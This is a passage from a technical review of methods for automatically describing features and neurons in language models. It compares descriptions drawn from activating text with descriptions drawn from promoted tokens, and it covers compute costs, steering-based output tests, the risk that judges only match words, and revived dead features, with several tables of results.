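| TokenChange | 9.9 × 10¹³ | Two runs over 32 prompts of 128 tokens, which serve one neuron |

The TokenChange figure does not cover all of the neurons. Covering them all would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 300 times as many as MaxAct. With the 32-token prompts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, it would still take about 75 times as many.

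The comparison between MaxAct and VocabProj is more reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each token, which is the usual estimate for training. Running a model takes only about two, so the advantage of VocabProj is probably closer to 50-fold than to the 140-fold in the table. The advantage grows with the size of the corpus, and they estimate it at seven to eight orders of magnitude for a corpus the size of The Pile. They also report that SAE features take roughly ten times as much compute as neurons with every method.

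None of these figures includes the explainer, which can easily use more compute than everything else. EleutherAI's prompts averaged 963 tokens, and its main explainer was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, reading one prompt takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, so two descriptions take about as many operations as projecting every neuron in Gemma-2 2B. Describing all 240,000 neurons this way would take roughly 800 times the MaxAct figure.

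A smaller explainer model is much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the price of a million explanations at $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, replacing text with tokens saves little overall unless it also shortens the prompt. VocabProj's more important advantage may be that it needs no corpus.

### Training a model to describe a decoder direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without both passages and token lists. They insert a feature's decoder direction into a language model and train the model to say what it means. The prompt is the same for every feature and ends with "The target concept is:". At the last four token positions of the prompt, they change the residual stream h at the SAE's layer to

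h + α n d / ‖d‖

where n is the average length of the residual vectors at those positions and α is 0.2. Every feature therefore gets a push of the same relative strength, whatever the length of its decoder direction. The later layers process the result, and the model writes a description of up to 15 tokens. Training changes only the parts of the model after the insertion point.

Meng and colleagues used labels from Neuronpedia as training targets, which they describe as based on activating text. They first inspected 200 features from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of these, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern, and the label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. They therefore had a language model compare labels with passages, and kept only specific labels that matched nearly all of the passages.

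So the model's input comes from the feature's output side, while its target describes what activates the feature. The two may not be fully separate, because the reasoning behind one Neuronpedia label, for a feature from the same family of SAEs, also cites promoted tokens. The filter would still remove any label that didn't fit the activating text.

The model can learn this task only if the decoder direction contains information about when the feature activates. It plausibly does, since Liu and Deng found that encoder and decoder directions are quite similar in most layers of Gemma-2-9B. Without training, Gemma 3 27B matched the Neuronpedia label for 1.6% of test features at layer 16. Training on 1,500 examples raised this to 36.4%, and 48,000 examples raised it to 52.3%. The judge was lenient and accepted descriptions that were broader or narrower than the label, or strongly associated with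 it. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with a label doesn't establish that a description is correct.

Agreement was much lower near the end of the model. The table shows the results for 12,000 training examples per layer, along with the number of layers left to process the direction.

| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | Layers left | Agreement with label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45 | 48.1% |
| 31 | 30 | 39.4% |
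| 40 | 21 | 40.3% |
| 53 | 8 | 24.5% |

There are at least two possible explanations, both inferences that Meng and colleagues didn't test. One is that late decoder directions mainly carry information about the output, which would make it harder to recover a label based on activating text. This would fit the evidence that features and neurons near the end of a model are more directly involved in predicting the next token. It would also mean some "wrong" descriptions were reasonable accounts of what the feature does.

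Meng and colleagues themselves suggest the other explanation, which is that fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. They also warn that each layer has its own SAE, so the features being compared may differ in other ways. Messier activating text for late features is unlikely to explain the decline, because the filter removed features with messy text at every layer.

Changing the insertion point could help to separate these explanations. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but always inserts the direction after the model's second layer, even if the direction comes from a much later one. If the decline occurs because too few layers remain after the insertion point, training Meng and colleagues' model this way should remove most of it. If late directions mainly describe the output, agreement with text-based labels should stay low, and agreement with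 descriptions of promoted tokens should be higher.

SAEExplainer can't settle the question, because its training favours the input side even more strongly. After first training the explainer on Neuronpedia labels, He and colleagues generate several descriptions of each feature and have a language model write text to match each one. They then train the explainer to prefer descriptions whose text activates the feature more. This procedure rewards a description of what the feature promotes only if it also helps predict what activates the feature.

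## How input-based and output-based descriptions of one feature differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features side by side and found that the two matched for fewer than half. The features came from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, with 50 from the residual stream and 50 from MLP layers. They left out TokenChange because its descriptions often resembled those of VocabProj. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

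| Relation | Share | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | The descriptions match | Both concern genres of storytelling |
| Composition | 23% | Each covers a different aspect, and together they give a fuller account | Input: political events and milestones. Output: days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text | Output: birdwatching and ornithology in general |
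| Different | 13% | The descriptions have no clear relation | Input: notable places, organisations and events. Output: self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

The "war" feature is an example of composition. Because the sample has only 100 features, the true share of similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 51%.

These shares also don't represent all SAE features, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed two tests. The first checks whether a description predicts what activates the feature, and the second whether it matches the text the model generates when the feature is amplified. An input-based description unrelated to the output will usually fail the second test, so the selection probably removed many of the features whose input-based and output-based descriptions differ most.

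Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found less agreement. Their language-model agent, DAFI, describes the input and output sides of a feature, tests the descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds. Each description had to pass only the test for its own side, and both descriptions passed for 215 of 250 features from Gemma-2-2B. The two descriptions expressed the same core concept for 29.3% of these 215 features. For 63.7%, the concepts were different but linked, which they call a "Shift", and for the other 7% they couldn't establish a link.

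The boundary between "same" and "Shift" is a matter of judgement. In Liu and colleagues' classification, a feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" has the same input and output concept, but one that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" is a Shift. A more generous reader could easily get a figure closer to 41%.

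### The next token is usually a different word

Some disagreement arises because a feature activates on the text so far but affects the next token, which is usually a different word.

Feature 5635, from the MLP SAE at layer 19, is the composition example in the table. In a blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues list the words that activate it most: "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". The tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Words from the two lists combine into phrases such as "election year", "inauguration day" and "opening weekend". The feature seems to activate on events and help the model continue with a unit of time.

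Reading the lists together also corrects both descriptions. MaxAct's "political events" doesn't fit "Race" or "funeral", and VocabProj's description mentions scheduling and planning, which neither list supports. We could test the combined reading. If it is right, the feature should promote "year" after "election", but "year" on its own needn't activate the feature.

Pairing the words this way doesn't always work. One of DAFI's features responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". "Tourism Malibu" isn't a phrase, so this feature probably makes a topic more likely rather than completing an expression.

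In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated how often text-based labels miss a feature's role in prediction. They checked the first 50 features of a layer-20 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, using labels from EleutherAI's Delphi library, and judged that seven were really about the next token. Feature 11, for instance, predicts a next token related to applications. A language model scored 55% when it used that description to predict which sentences activate the feature, and 85.5% when it used Delphi's label.

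Parkhamchuk and Payne call the automated labels for such features wrong, but a label that scores 85.5% must be roughly right about the input. It leaves out the feature's effect on the output. They also built an agent that could steer with a feature to see this effect, but the agent rarely did so because describing the output didn't improve its score.

### Features labelled by what they make the model say

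A feature's layer affects whether its inputs or its outputs are easier to describe. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which activate on particular tokens and are common in early layers, from "output features", which promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work to label.

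The input-based and output-based descriptions of a feature can disagree even when the feature itself is clear. Liu and Deng point out that a feature's inputs can be interpretable when its outputs are not, and vice versa. If only one side is readable, the explainer may invent a theme for the other, and the two descriptions won't match.

Ameisen and colleagues label output features "say X", where X is what the feature promotes. They assign most labels by hand, using the text that activates a feature, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its connections to other features. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

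In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying each word's first letter in the right position, which then activate a "say DAG" feature. The "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and later. "The word 'analytics'" may be an accurate input-based label for the "Analytics" features, but on this prompt they mainly contribute the letter A.

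*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested labels like these by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". One group of features represents "capital", and another, "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group made the "say a capital" group less active but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

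This is good evidence for the "say" label, especially because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring the effects. But the evidence comes from groups of features they assembled by hand, in an example they selected because the method worked. They estimate that their graphs of feature interactions give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warn that the short labels are very rough.

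Two features can also concern the same word but have different roles. Lindsey and colleagues had the model continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. A separate "say rabbit" feature was active just before the word.

The planning feature influences a word that comes several tokens later. A similar feature from another poem activates on the word "green" in many contexts, so "the word green" is a fair input-based label. When Lindsey and colleagues steered towards "green" and away from "rabbit", the last word of the line changed only if they intervened at the line break.

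### Specific triggers and broad effects

In the abstraction group, a feature responds to something specific and promotes a broader class of words. DAFI found one in layer 0 that responds to Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Another, in layer 6, responds to trucks and promotes "load", "freight" and "sleeper".

A feature's output-based description may be broader than its input-based one because related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors. A decoder direction that promotes "King" will often promote "Prince" as well. An encoder can respond to a single monarch, but a decoder direction can less easily promote one royal word without promoting others.

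Some of the abstraction that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed may come from VocabProj rather than from the features. VocabProj gives the explainer a list of single tokens, and a rare name like "Mswati" probably takes several tokens, so it can't appear in full. The explainer then has to find a theme shared by many tokens, which favours a general category.

A feature can also respond to a broad category of input but promote specific tokens. For example, a layer-12 feature responds to currency terms in general and promotes tokens for particular countries and nationalities, such as "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican".

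### Telling a wrong description from a real disagreement

Descriptions can also disagree because one of them is wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that Delphi had described one feature as detecting "short substrings", but the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Delphi had described another as detecting the preposition "on", but that feature responded to nouns related to television.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example of an unrelated pair may be a similar case. Both descriptions are vague, and TokenChange's description of the same feature mentions the term "general". The VocabProj description, which mentions "generalization" and self-reflection, could be a theme constructed from forms of that word. If so, the inputs that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes might be related in a way that neither description captures.

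When the two descriptions disagree, the first step is to test the input-based one against the inputs that activate the feature and the output-based one against the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test is lenient because it compares sentences that fit the description with completely unrelated ones. The description "political events" could pass even if the feature responds only to the word "election".

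DAFI's test is stricter. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature, and others that are close in meaning but shouldn't. If A is the share of the first set that activates the feature and B is the share of the second set that doesn't, the input score is

2AB / (A + B)

A description that is too broad might have A = 1 and B = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. A description passes only if A and B are both at least 0.8.

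For the output side, DAFI amplifies the feature and measures how each token's logit changes. To compute the score, it takes the total rise for promoted tokens that fit the description, subtracts the total fall for suppressed tokens that fit it, and divides the result by the total rise for all promoted tokens. If the promoted tokens rise by 10 in total and those that fit the description account for 7, the score is 0.7, above the pass mark of 0.5. If the description also fits suppressed tokens that fall by 3 in total, the score drops to 0.4 and the description fails. The subtraction penalises descriptions that confuse promotion with suppression, an easy mistake to make with VocabProj's prompt.

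Descriptions of rare features are hard to test on random text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical feature that activates only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, or about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a roughly 90% chance of containing no activations, in which case it couldn't show whether a description was right. Writing prompts to fit the description helps, but if the description mentions only Socrates, those prompts won't reveal that the feature also activates on Los Angeles.

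If both descriptions pass, the disagreement is probably real, and the remaining step is to look for a link between them. DAFI looks for one by amplifying the feature in text that activates it, so that the output evidence comes from contexts where the feature is normally used. For example, one layer-0 feature responds to "progress" and related forms, and promotes British English such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Both of its descriptions passed. Liu and colleagues found no supported link between them, but one may still exist.

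It is also easy to find links that aren't there. DAFI connects a feature's response to "alone" with its promotion of "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" by proposing that isolation evokes negative emotion. This is plausible, but a language model can probably produce a plausible link between almost any two lists. Two researchers who rated 40 of DAFI's explanations agreed with its pass or fail decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time, which shows that people find the links convincing too. A useful control would pair the input description of one feature with the output description of another and measure how often the judge still finds a link.

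### When promoted tokens reveal the input

The tokens a feature promotes can sometimes help researchers find what activates it. A feature is called "dead" if it never activates on the text researchers have sampled. MaxAct can't describe a dead feature, but the feature's decoder direction still gives a list of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead.

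They took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data and tried to activate each one with two kinds of prompt:

- 150 sentences that Gemini wrote to fit the feature's output-based descriptions
- 1,450 sequences consisting of the start token, which marks the beginning of a text, and between 1 and 32 tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists

A feature counted as revived if any of these prompts activated it. The prompts revived 62% of the residual stream features (491) and 9.1% of the MLP features (85). The 62% figure doesn't quite fit the description of the sample, since an even split would give 925 features of each type, and 491 is 53% of 925.

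For 423 of the 576 revived features, the successful prompt was the start token followed by a single listed token. This shows that the features can activate, but is weaker evidence that they activate in ordinary text.

Some features that look dead probably do activate on the right input. Neuronpedia's sample of text contains only 3.2 million tokens, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000, so many rare tokens may not occur in the sample at all. A feature for one of those tokens would look dead in that sample.

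However, promoted tokens could revive a residual stream feature even if it has no role in normal text. Right after the start token, the model has almost no context, so the residual stream depends mainly on the current token. Because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, a promoted token's embedding points partly along the feature's decoder direction. If the encoder direction is similar, the token will push the feature towards activating. An SAE trained on MLP outputs doesn't receive the embedding directly, which would fit the much lower revival rate for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

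They also don't report a control with random tokens from the vocabulary, so we don't know how many features 1,450 arbitrary sequences would have revived. They used tokens from both ends of each list, so some features may have responded to tokens they suppress.

The 70 features that Gemini's sentences revived are better evidence of natural use, although they make up less than 4% of the original sample. One residual stream feature in layer 23 promotes tokens related to games and players. A line about "Player Agency", choices and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about games. For this feature, the output-based description led to a realistic input and matched the feature's effect.

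DAFI's experiments give some idea of how informative single tokens are for features in general. For 100 features, Liu and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary after the start token and had DAFI describe what activated the feature. The first descriptions had an input score of 72.7%, compared with 82.1% when DAFI started from Neuronpedia's passages. After revision, which could include trying tokens in other contexts, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%. Single-token prompts are therefore a reasonable starting point, but these features weren't selected for being dead. A more direct check for a revived feature would be to search a large corpus for the token that activated it and see whether the feature also activates on that token in ordinary sentences.

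## Testing descriptions against steered text

If a description captures how a feature affects the output, a reader should be able to use it to recognise text the model wrote while steered with that feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues based an output test on this idea and ran it alongside their input test on 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

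### How the two tests work

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the input test to compare the four kinds of token list. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so one weak activation among the first five is enough if the feature doesn't activate on the other nine sentences.

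The output test has four steps:

1. Give the model three short openings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:".
2. Clamp the feature at every position and let the model write up to 25 tokens. Repeat this with four clamping values, which gives 12 texts.
3. Do the same with two other features, picked at random.
4. Show the description and the three sets of texts to a judge, GPT-4o mini, and ask which set came from the described feature.

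The judge has to pick one of the three sets, so guessing would be right a third of the time. If we assume that the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, a score of p means that it recognised the set for a share of features equal to

(p − 1/3) / (2/3)

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to recognising one feature in four.

### Setting the steering strength

Clamping every feature to the same activation would make the comparison unfair, because some features change the output much more than others at the same activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead choose clamping values that change the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. If p_t is the normal probability of token t and q_t is its probability under steering, one version of the formula is

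KL = Σ p_t ln(p_t / q_t)

The result is 0 if steering changes nothing. In the toy model, where "war" normally has a probability of 1%, reaching a KL divergence of 0.25 takes an activation of about 3.1, which raises the probability of "war" to 23%. Reaching 0.5 takes an activation of 3.8, which raises it to 39%.

These two values, 0.25 and 0.5, are the targets in the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 Gemma features, which gave similar scores but worse text. At the higher setting, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over. The divergence is matched only for one next-token prediction, averaged over the openings, so two features with the same divergence at the start could still affect the rest of the text to different degrees.

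Each target gives one positive and one negative clamping value. Half of the 12 texts therefore come from clamping the feature below zero, which never happens in normal use because these SAEs have no negative activations. One feature had the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive values, the model wrote about an opioid epidemic and a migration crisis. With negative values, it wrote about films and software, which the judge can't match to the description.

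The negative values also reverse the feature's direct effect, so they promote the tokens the feature normally suppresses. A VocabProj or TokenChange description that names the suppressed tokens can still match the six texts with negative clamping, so the output test doesn't reliably detect descriptions that have the effect backwards. This may give the two output-based methods an advantage over MaxAct, whose explainer gets no information about suppressed tokens.

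### Results of the output test

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Raw" means one explainer received all the evidence, and "Concat" means Gur-Arieh and colleagues joined the separate descriptions. The 95% confidence intervals range from ±1.9 to ±2.9 points.

| Method | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 MLP | GPT-2 residual | GPT-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
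|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 49.6 | 44.1 | 34.0 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 56.5 | 37.2 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 54.9 | 40.3 | 72.0 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Raw, MaxAct + VocabProj | 52.0 | 38.6 | 68.9 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Raw, MaxAct + TokenChange | 61.9 | 46.2 | 68.0 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| Raw, VocabProj + TokenChange | 63.0 | 46.6 | 67.4 | 50.7 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 44.3 |
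| Raw, all three | 64.9 | 48.7 | 71.2 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 41.8 |
| Concat, all three | 66.9 | 49.9 | 75.4 | 55.5 | 46.9 | 37.2 | 44.6 |

On Gemma's residual stream features, both output-based methods beat MaxAct. Corrected for guessing, the judge's recognition rate was about 24% with MaxAct descriptions, 35% with VocabProj and 32% with TokenChange.

VocabProj scored higher than MaxAct in four of the seven groups and lower in the other three. It scored 7.6 points lower on Llama's residual stream features, a slightly larger gap than its lead on Gemma's. MaxAct had the highest score of the three methods on GPT-2's residual stream features, although the differences there are too small to mean much. TokenChange was more consistent and beat MaxAct in six groups, but by only 0.2 points on Llama's residual stream features.

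Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the results more strongly than this. They write that the output-based methods win on the output test across all models and feature types, and in their blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, they write that these methods "consistently outperform" MaxAct. In the paper, they also mention margins of up to 15 to 30 points, but gaps that large between single methods appear only on the input test. On the output test, the largest gap in favour of an output-based method is 8.9 points, for VocabProj on the Instruct neurons.

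VocabProj's poor result on Llama's residual stream might come from the early layers, where Llama's features rarely have readable lists of promoted tokens. TokenChange, which includes the response of later layers, did much better on the same features. But VocabProj slightly outscored TokenChange on the Instruct neurons, so this explanation can't account for every difference between the two methods.

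For several groups of MLP features, the scores are barely above guessing. MaxAct got 35.1% on Gemma's MLP features and 34.0% on GPT-2's, and neither is distinguishable from the 33.3% expected from guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer with because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. However, they had already matched the size of each feature's effect on the next token. More likely, the change doesn't produce a theme that a judge can recognise in 25 tokens.

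### Combined descriptions and the input test

Combining methods gave a higher output score than the best single method in every group except the Instruct neurons. The input scores, also in percent, show a different pattern.

| Method | Gemma-2 residual | Gemma-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 residual | Llama-3.1 MLP | GPT-2 residual | GPT-2 MLP | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 50.4 | 30.3 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 85.6 |
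| VocabProj | 50.1 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 6.3 | 71.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 22.3 | 21.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 6.1 | 74.0 |
| Raw, MaxAct + VocabProj | 66.9 | 56.6 | 36.9 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 51.2 | 86.7 |
| Raw, MaxAct + TokenChange | 67.0 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 65.8 | 58.8 | 51.1 | 87.2 |
| Raw, VocabProj + TokenChange | 53.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 72.4 |
| Raw, all three | 66.6 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 86.2 |
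| Concat, all three | 57.7 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 24.4 | 84.9 |

(The neurons score much higher partly because they are rarely at exactly zero. Even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time, whereas an SAE feature would usually stay silent on all ten sentences and fail.)

MaxAct scored highest on the input test in every group, usually by a wide margin. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that VocabProj and TokenChange can often replace it using less compute, and point out that the two combined come within 3.5 points of MaxAct on Gemma's residual stream features. In the other six groups, the same combination trails MaxAct by 9 to 34 points.

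Adding promoted tokens to the activating text improved the input score in all seven groups, by 15 points for GPT-2's residual stream. The tokens may help the explainer identify what the passages have in common, as they did with EleutherAI's pronoun feature. But the descriptions also differ in format. The explainer for the combined methods writes one or two sentences about both sides of the feature, while most MaxAct descriptions are Neuronpedia's published labels. A fairer baseline would use the longer format with activating text alone.

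Raw combinations did better on the input test and Concat did better on the output test for most SAE features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect this is due to length, because Gemini has more to write about when a description is long, while a concise description is easier to match to a text. That seems to conflict with Concat's result on the output test, since Concat makes long descriptions by joining three complete ones. Concat may do well there because its descriptions contain several themes, and the judge could match any of them to the text. Joining three descriptions from repeated runs of one method would show how much of the gain comes from having more attempts.

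More attempts can't be the full explanation, though. On Gemma's residual stream features, a single description based on both token lists scored 63.0%, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for descriptions based on each list alone.

For the neurons, even improved input-based descriptions had a lower output score than VocabProj. The research group Transluce had generated several descriptions of each neuron from activating text and kept the one that best predicted its activations. This raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but the output score only from 36.9% to 39.0%, compared with VocabProj's 45.8%.

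### The effect of layer, and the human evaluation

VocabProj did worst on the output test in early layers and gradually improved towards the end of the model. One would expect this if later layers change or cancel much of an early feature's direct effect. It is another reason not to read the token lists of Gemma's early features as predictions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked their results against human judgment by having three graduate students take the output test for 100 features, using VocabProj descriptions. The researchers then applied a statistical test that compares how well the language model and each student agree with the other students. The model passed against all three students (p = 0.03). Because the model costs less than a person, the test allows it to do slightly worse, so passing shows that it is an acceptable substitute but not necessarily a better judge.

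Second, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 2B features for how well they captured the feature's inputs and its effect on the output. MaxAct scored higher than VocabProj on inputs but lower on outputs, and the Raw combination of all three methods scored highest on both. VocabProj's output ratings were a little lower than expected from the automatic test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people may struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts. They also warn that the input ratings may favour MaxAct, because the students compared its descriptions with the same data used to generate them.

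### Does the judge only match words?

Steering with a feature makes the model more likely to write the promoted tokens that its VocabProj description is based on. The judge could therefore pass the description by matching words between it and the steered text, without understanding what the feature does. The judge's instructions somewhat encourage this, since they tell it to look for the description's "literal words" or themes and say that noisy texts often contain the description's keywords.

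The feature for "urgent global issues" shows how a match could be superficial. One steered text mentions "an invasion of worms in my barn", which contains a word from the description but is not a global issue.

Several parts of the design limit the problem. The judge gets a sentence about the tokens rather than the list itself. The moderate steering strength usually keeps the model from repeating one word. The two other sets of text also come from steering, so the judge can't succeed just by picking the strangest set.

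The scores are also hard to explain by word matching alone. With VocabProj, the judge recognised only about a third of Gemma's residual stream features, when it should have recognised almost all of them if steered text reliably contained the listed words. On Llama's residual stream, descriptions from activating text scored higher than those based on the promoted tokens.

Word matching could account for most of VocabProj's passes, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report a control for it. One control would be to delete every token on the feature's list from the steered texts and run the judge again. If the score stayed high, the description would have to capture something beyond the listed words. The human evaluation can't rule out word matching because people can match words too.

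Choosing the comparison features at random also makes the test easier, because they will usually concern unrelated topics. The description "medicine" would then be enough to identify a feature that makes the model write about vaccines. Comparing the feature with others that promote similar tokens would show whether the description is specific enough.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the description will be used. Someone who wants to make a model mention vaccines more often may need to know only that the word will appear. But a test that rewards shared words provides very little information to someone who wants to change the model's attitude to vaccines.

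### Intervention scoring

EleutherAI's researchers had already proposed a different output test in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It has no comparison features and no multiple choice. A language model, the scorer, reads some text and assigns a probability to the feature's description. If z is the description, the score is

S = average of [ln P(z | steered text) − ln P(z | normal text)]

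where the average runs over many prompts, with one steered and one normal continuation for each. Suppose the scorer gives a description a probability of one in a million after the steered text and one in a hundred million after the normal text. The difference is ln 100, or about 4.6. A score near zero means that the steered text makes the description no more plausible than it was before.

The researchers also point out that a strong enough intervention is trivial to describe, because it can force the model to produce the same output whatever the prompt. They introduced the practice of fixing the steering strength by KL divergence, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues adopted.

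The test used layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. Descriptions of features from the trained SAE scored higher than descriptions of features from an untrained one, especially with stronger steering. They also scored higher than descriptions assigned to features at random, which shows that the score depends on having the right description for the feature.

The researchers then compared these scores with an input-based score called "fuzzing". In fuzzing, a language model receives passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description.

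This weak negative correlation is between the scores of two different descriptions of each feature. One was based on activating text and scored by fuzzing, and the other was based on the effects of intervening and scored by intervention. The correlation suggests that features with hard-to-describe inputs often have effects that are easier to describe. It doesn't mean that a description that does well on one test will do badly on the other. The result also comes from a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model, where features that promote particular tokens are fairly common.

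Intervention scoring is at least as vulnerable to word matching as the judge in the output test. Language models tend to give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the text, so the scorer would give "epidemics" a higher probability after a passage that mentions an epidemic. Subtracting the score for normal text doesn't remove this effect, because the word appears mainly in the steered text. Intervention scoring does have the advantage of producing a graded score instead of a pass or fail, so it can distinguish a barely recognisable effect from an obvious one.

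### FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each description on four measures, three for the input and one for the output:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the score reflects how often they activate the feature more than ordinary text does. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text wins, the score is |2P − 1|.
- Responsiveness: this uses the same formula, but compares natural texts that express the concept with natural texts that don't.
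- Purity: this measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept.
- Faithfulness: this measures how much steering increases the share of generated texts that express the concept.

For faithfulness, the model continues 50 natural texts for 30 tokens each, at several steering strengths. A language model rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. If R₀ is the share that does so with the feature set to zero, and R is the highest share at any strength, the score is

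(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 4% of continuations without the feature and in 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.25.

Puri and colleagues compared four kinds of description on SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their output-based method describes a feature by listing the ten words with the highest logit weights, without using an explainer.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
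|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words from activating text | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Ten most promoted words | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues' labels from activating text | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The list of promoted words had the highest faithfulness, and its input scores were close to those of Neuronpedia's labels. This seems to confirm Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main result with a different test, but the way Puri and colleagues measure faithfulness makes the comparison less convincing.

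The main problem is the steering strength. Puri and colleagues multiply the highest activation observed on natural text by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. At 50 times the normal maximum, the feature's direct effect probably overwhelms everything else, and the model may repeat a few promoted tokens. A description that just lists those tokens would then match the text perfectly. They acknowledge that they don't check whether the steered text is grammatical or meaningful. Because the formula uses the best setting, a single extreme strength can determine the score.

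Picking the best setting also raises scores by chance. If a concept appeared in 5% of continuations at every strength, random variation alone would give an average faithfulness of about 0.05.

They also measured faithfulness only for descriptions that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. A list of promoted words usually reaches those scores only if similar words activate the feature. The score of 0.29 may therefore come mainly from features that promote words similar to those that activate them, and the other methods may have been scored on different features. Another comparison in the same paper gives a faithfulness of 0.17 rather than 0.21 for both sets of labels, although their other three scores are unchanged.

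Puri and colleagues' experiments with the explainer are less affected by these problems, because all of the descriptions came from activating text. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, but faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Giving the explainer 50 activating passages instead of 5 left faithfulness at 0.17. So better use of activating text helped the descriptions predict inputs but not outputs, much as with Transluce's neuron descriptions.

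The test can barely detect when a feature suppresses a concept. Most concepts are already rare in ordinary text, so making one rarer barely changes how often it appears. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Later tests of both sides

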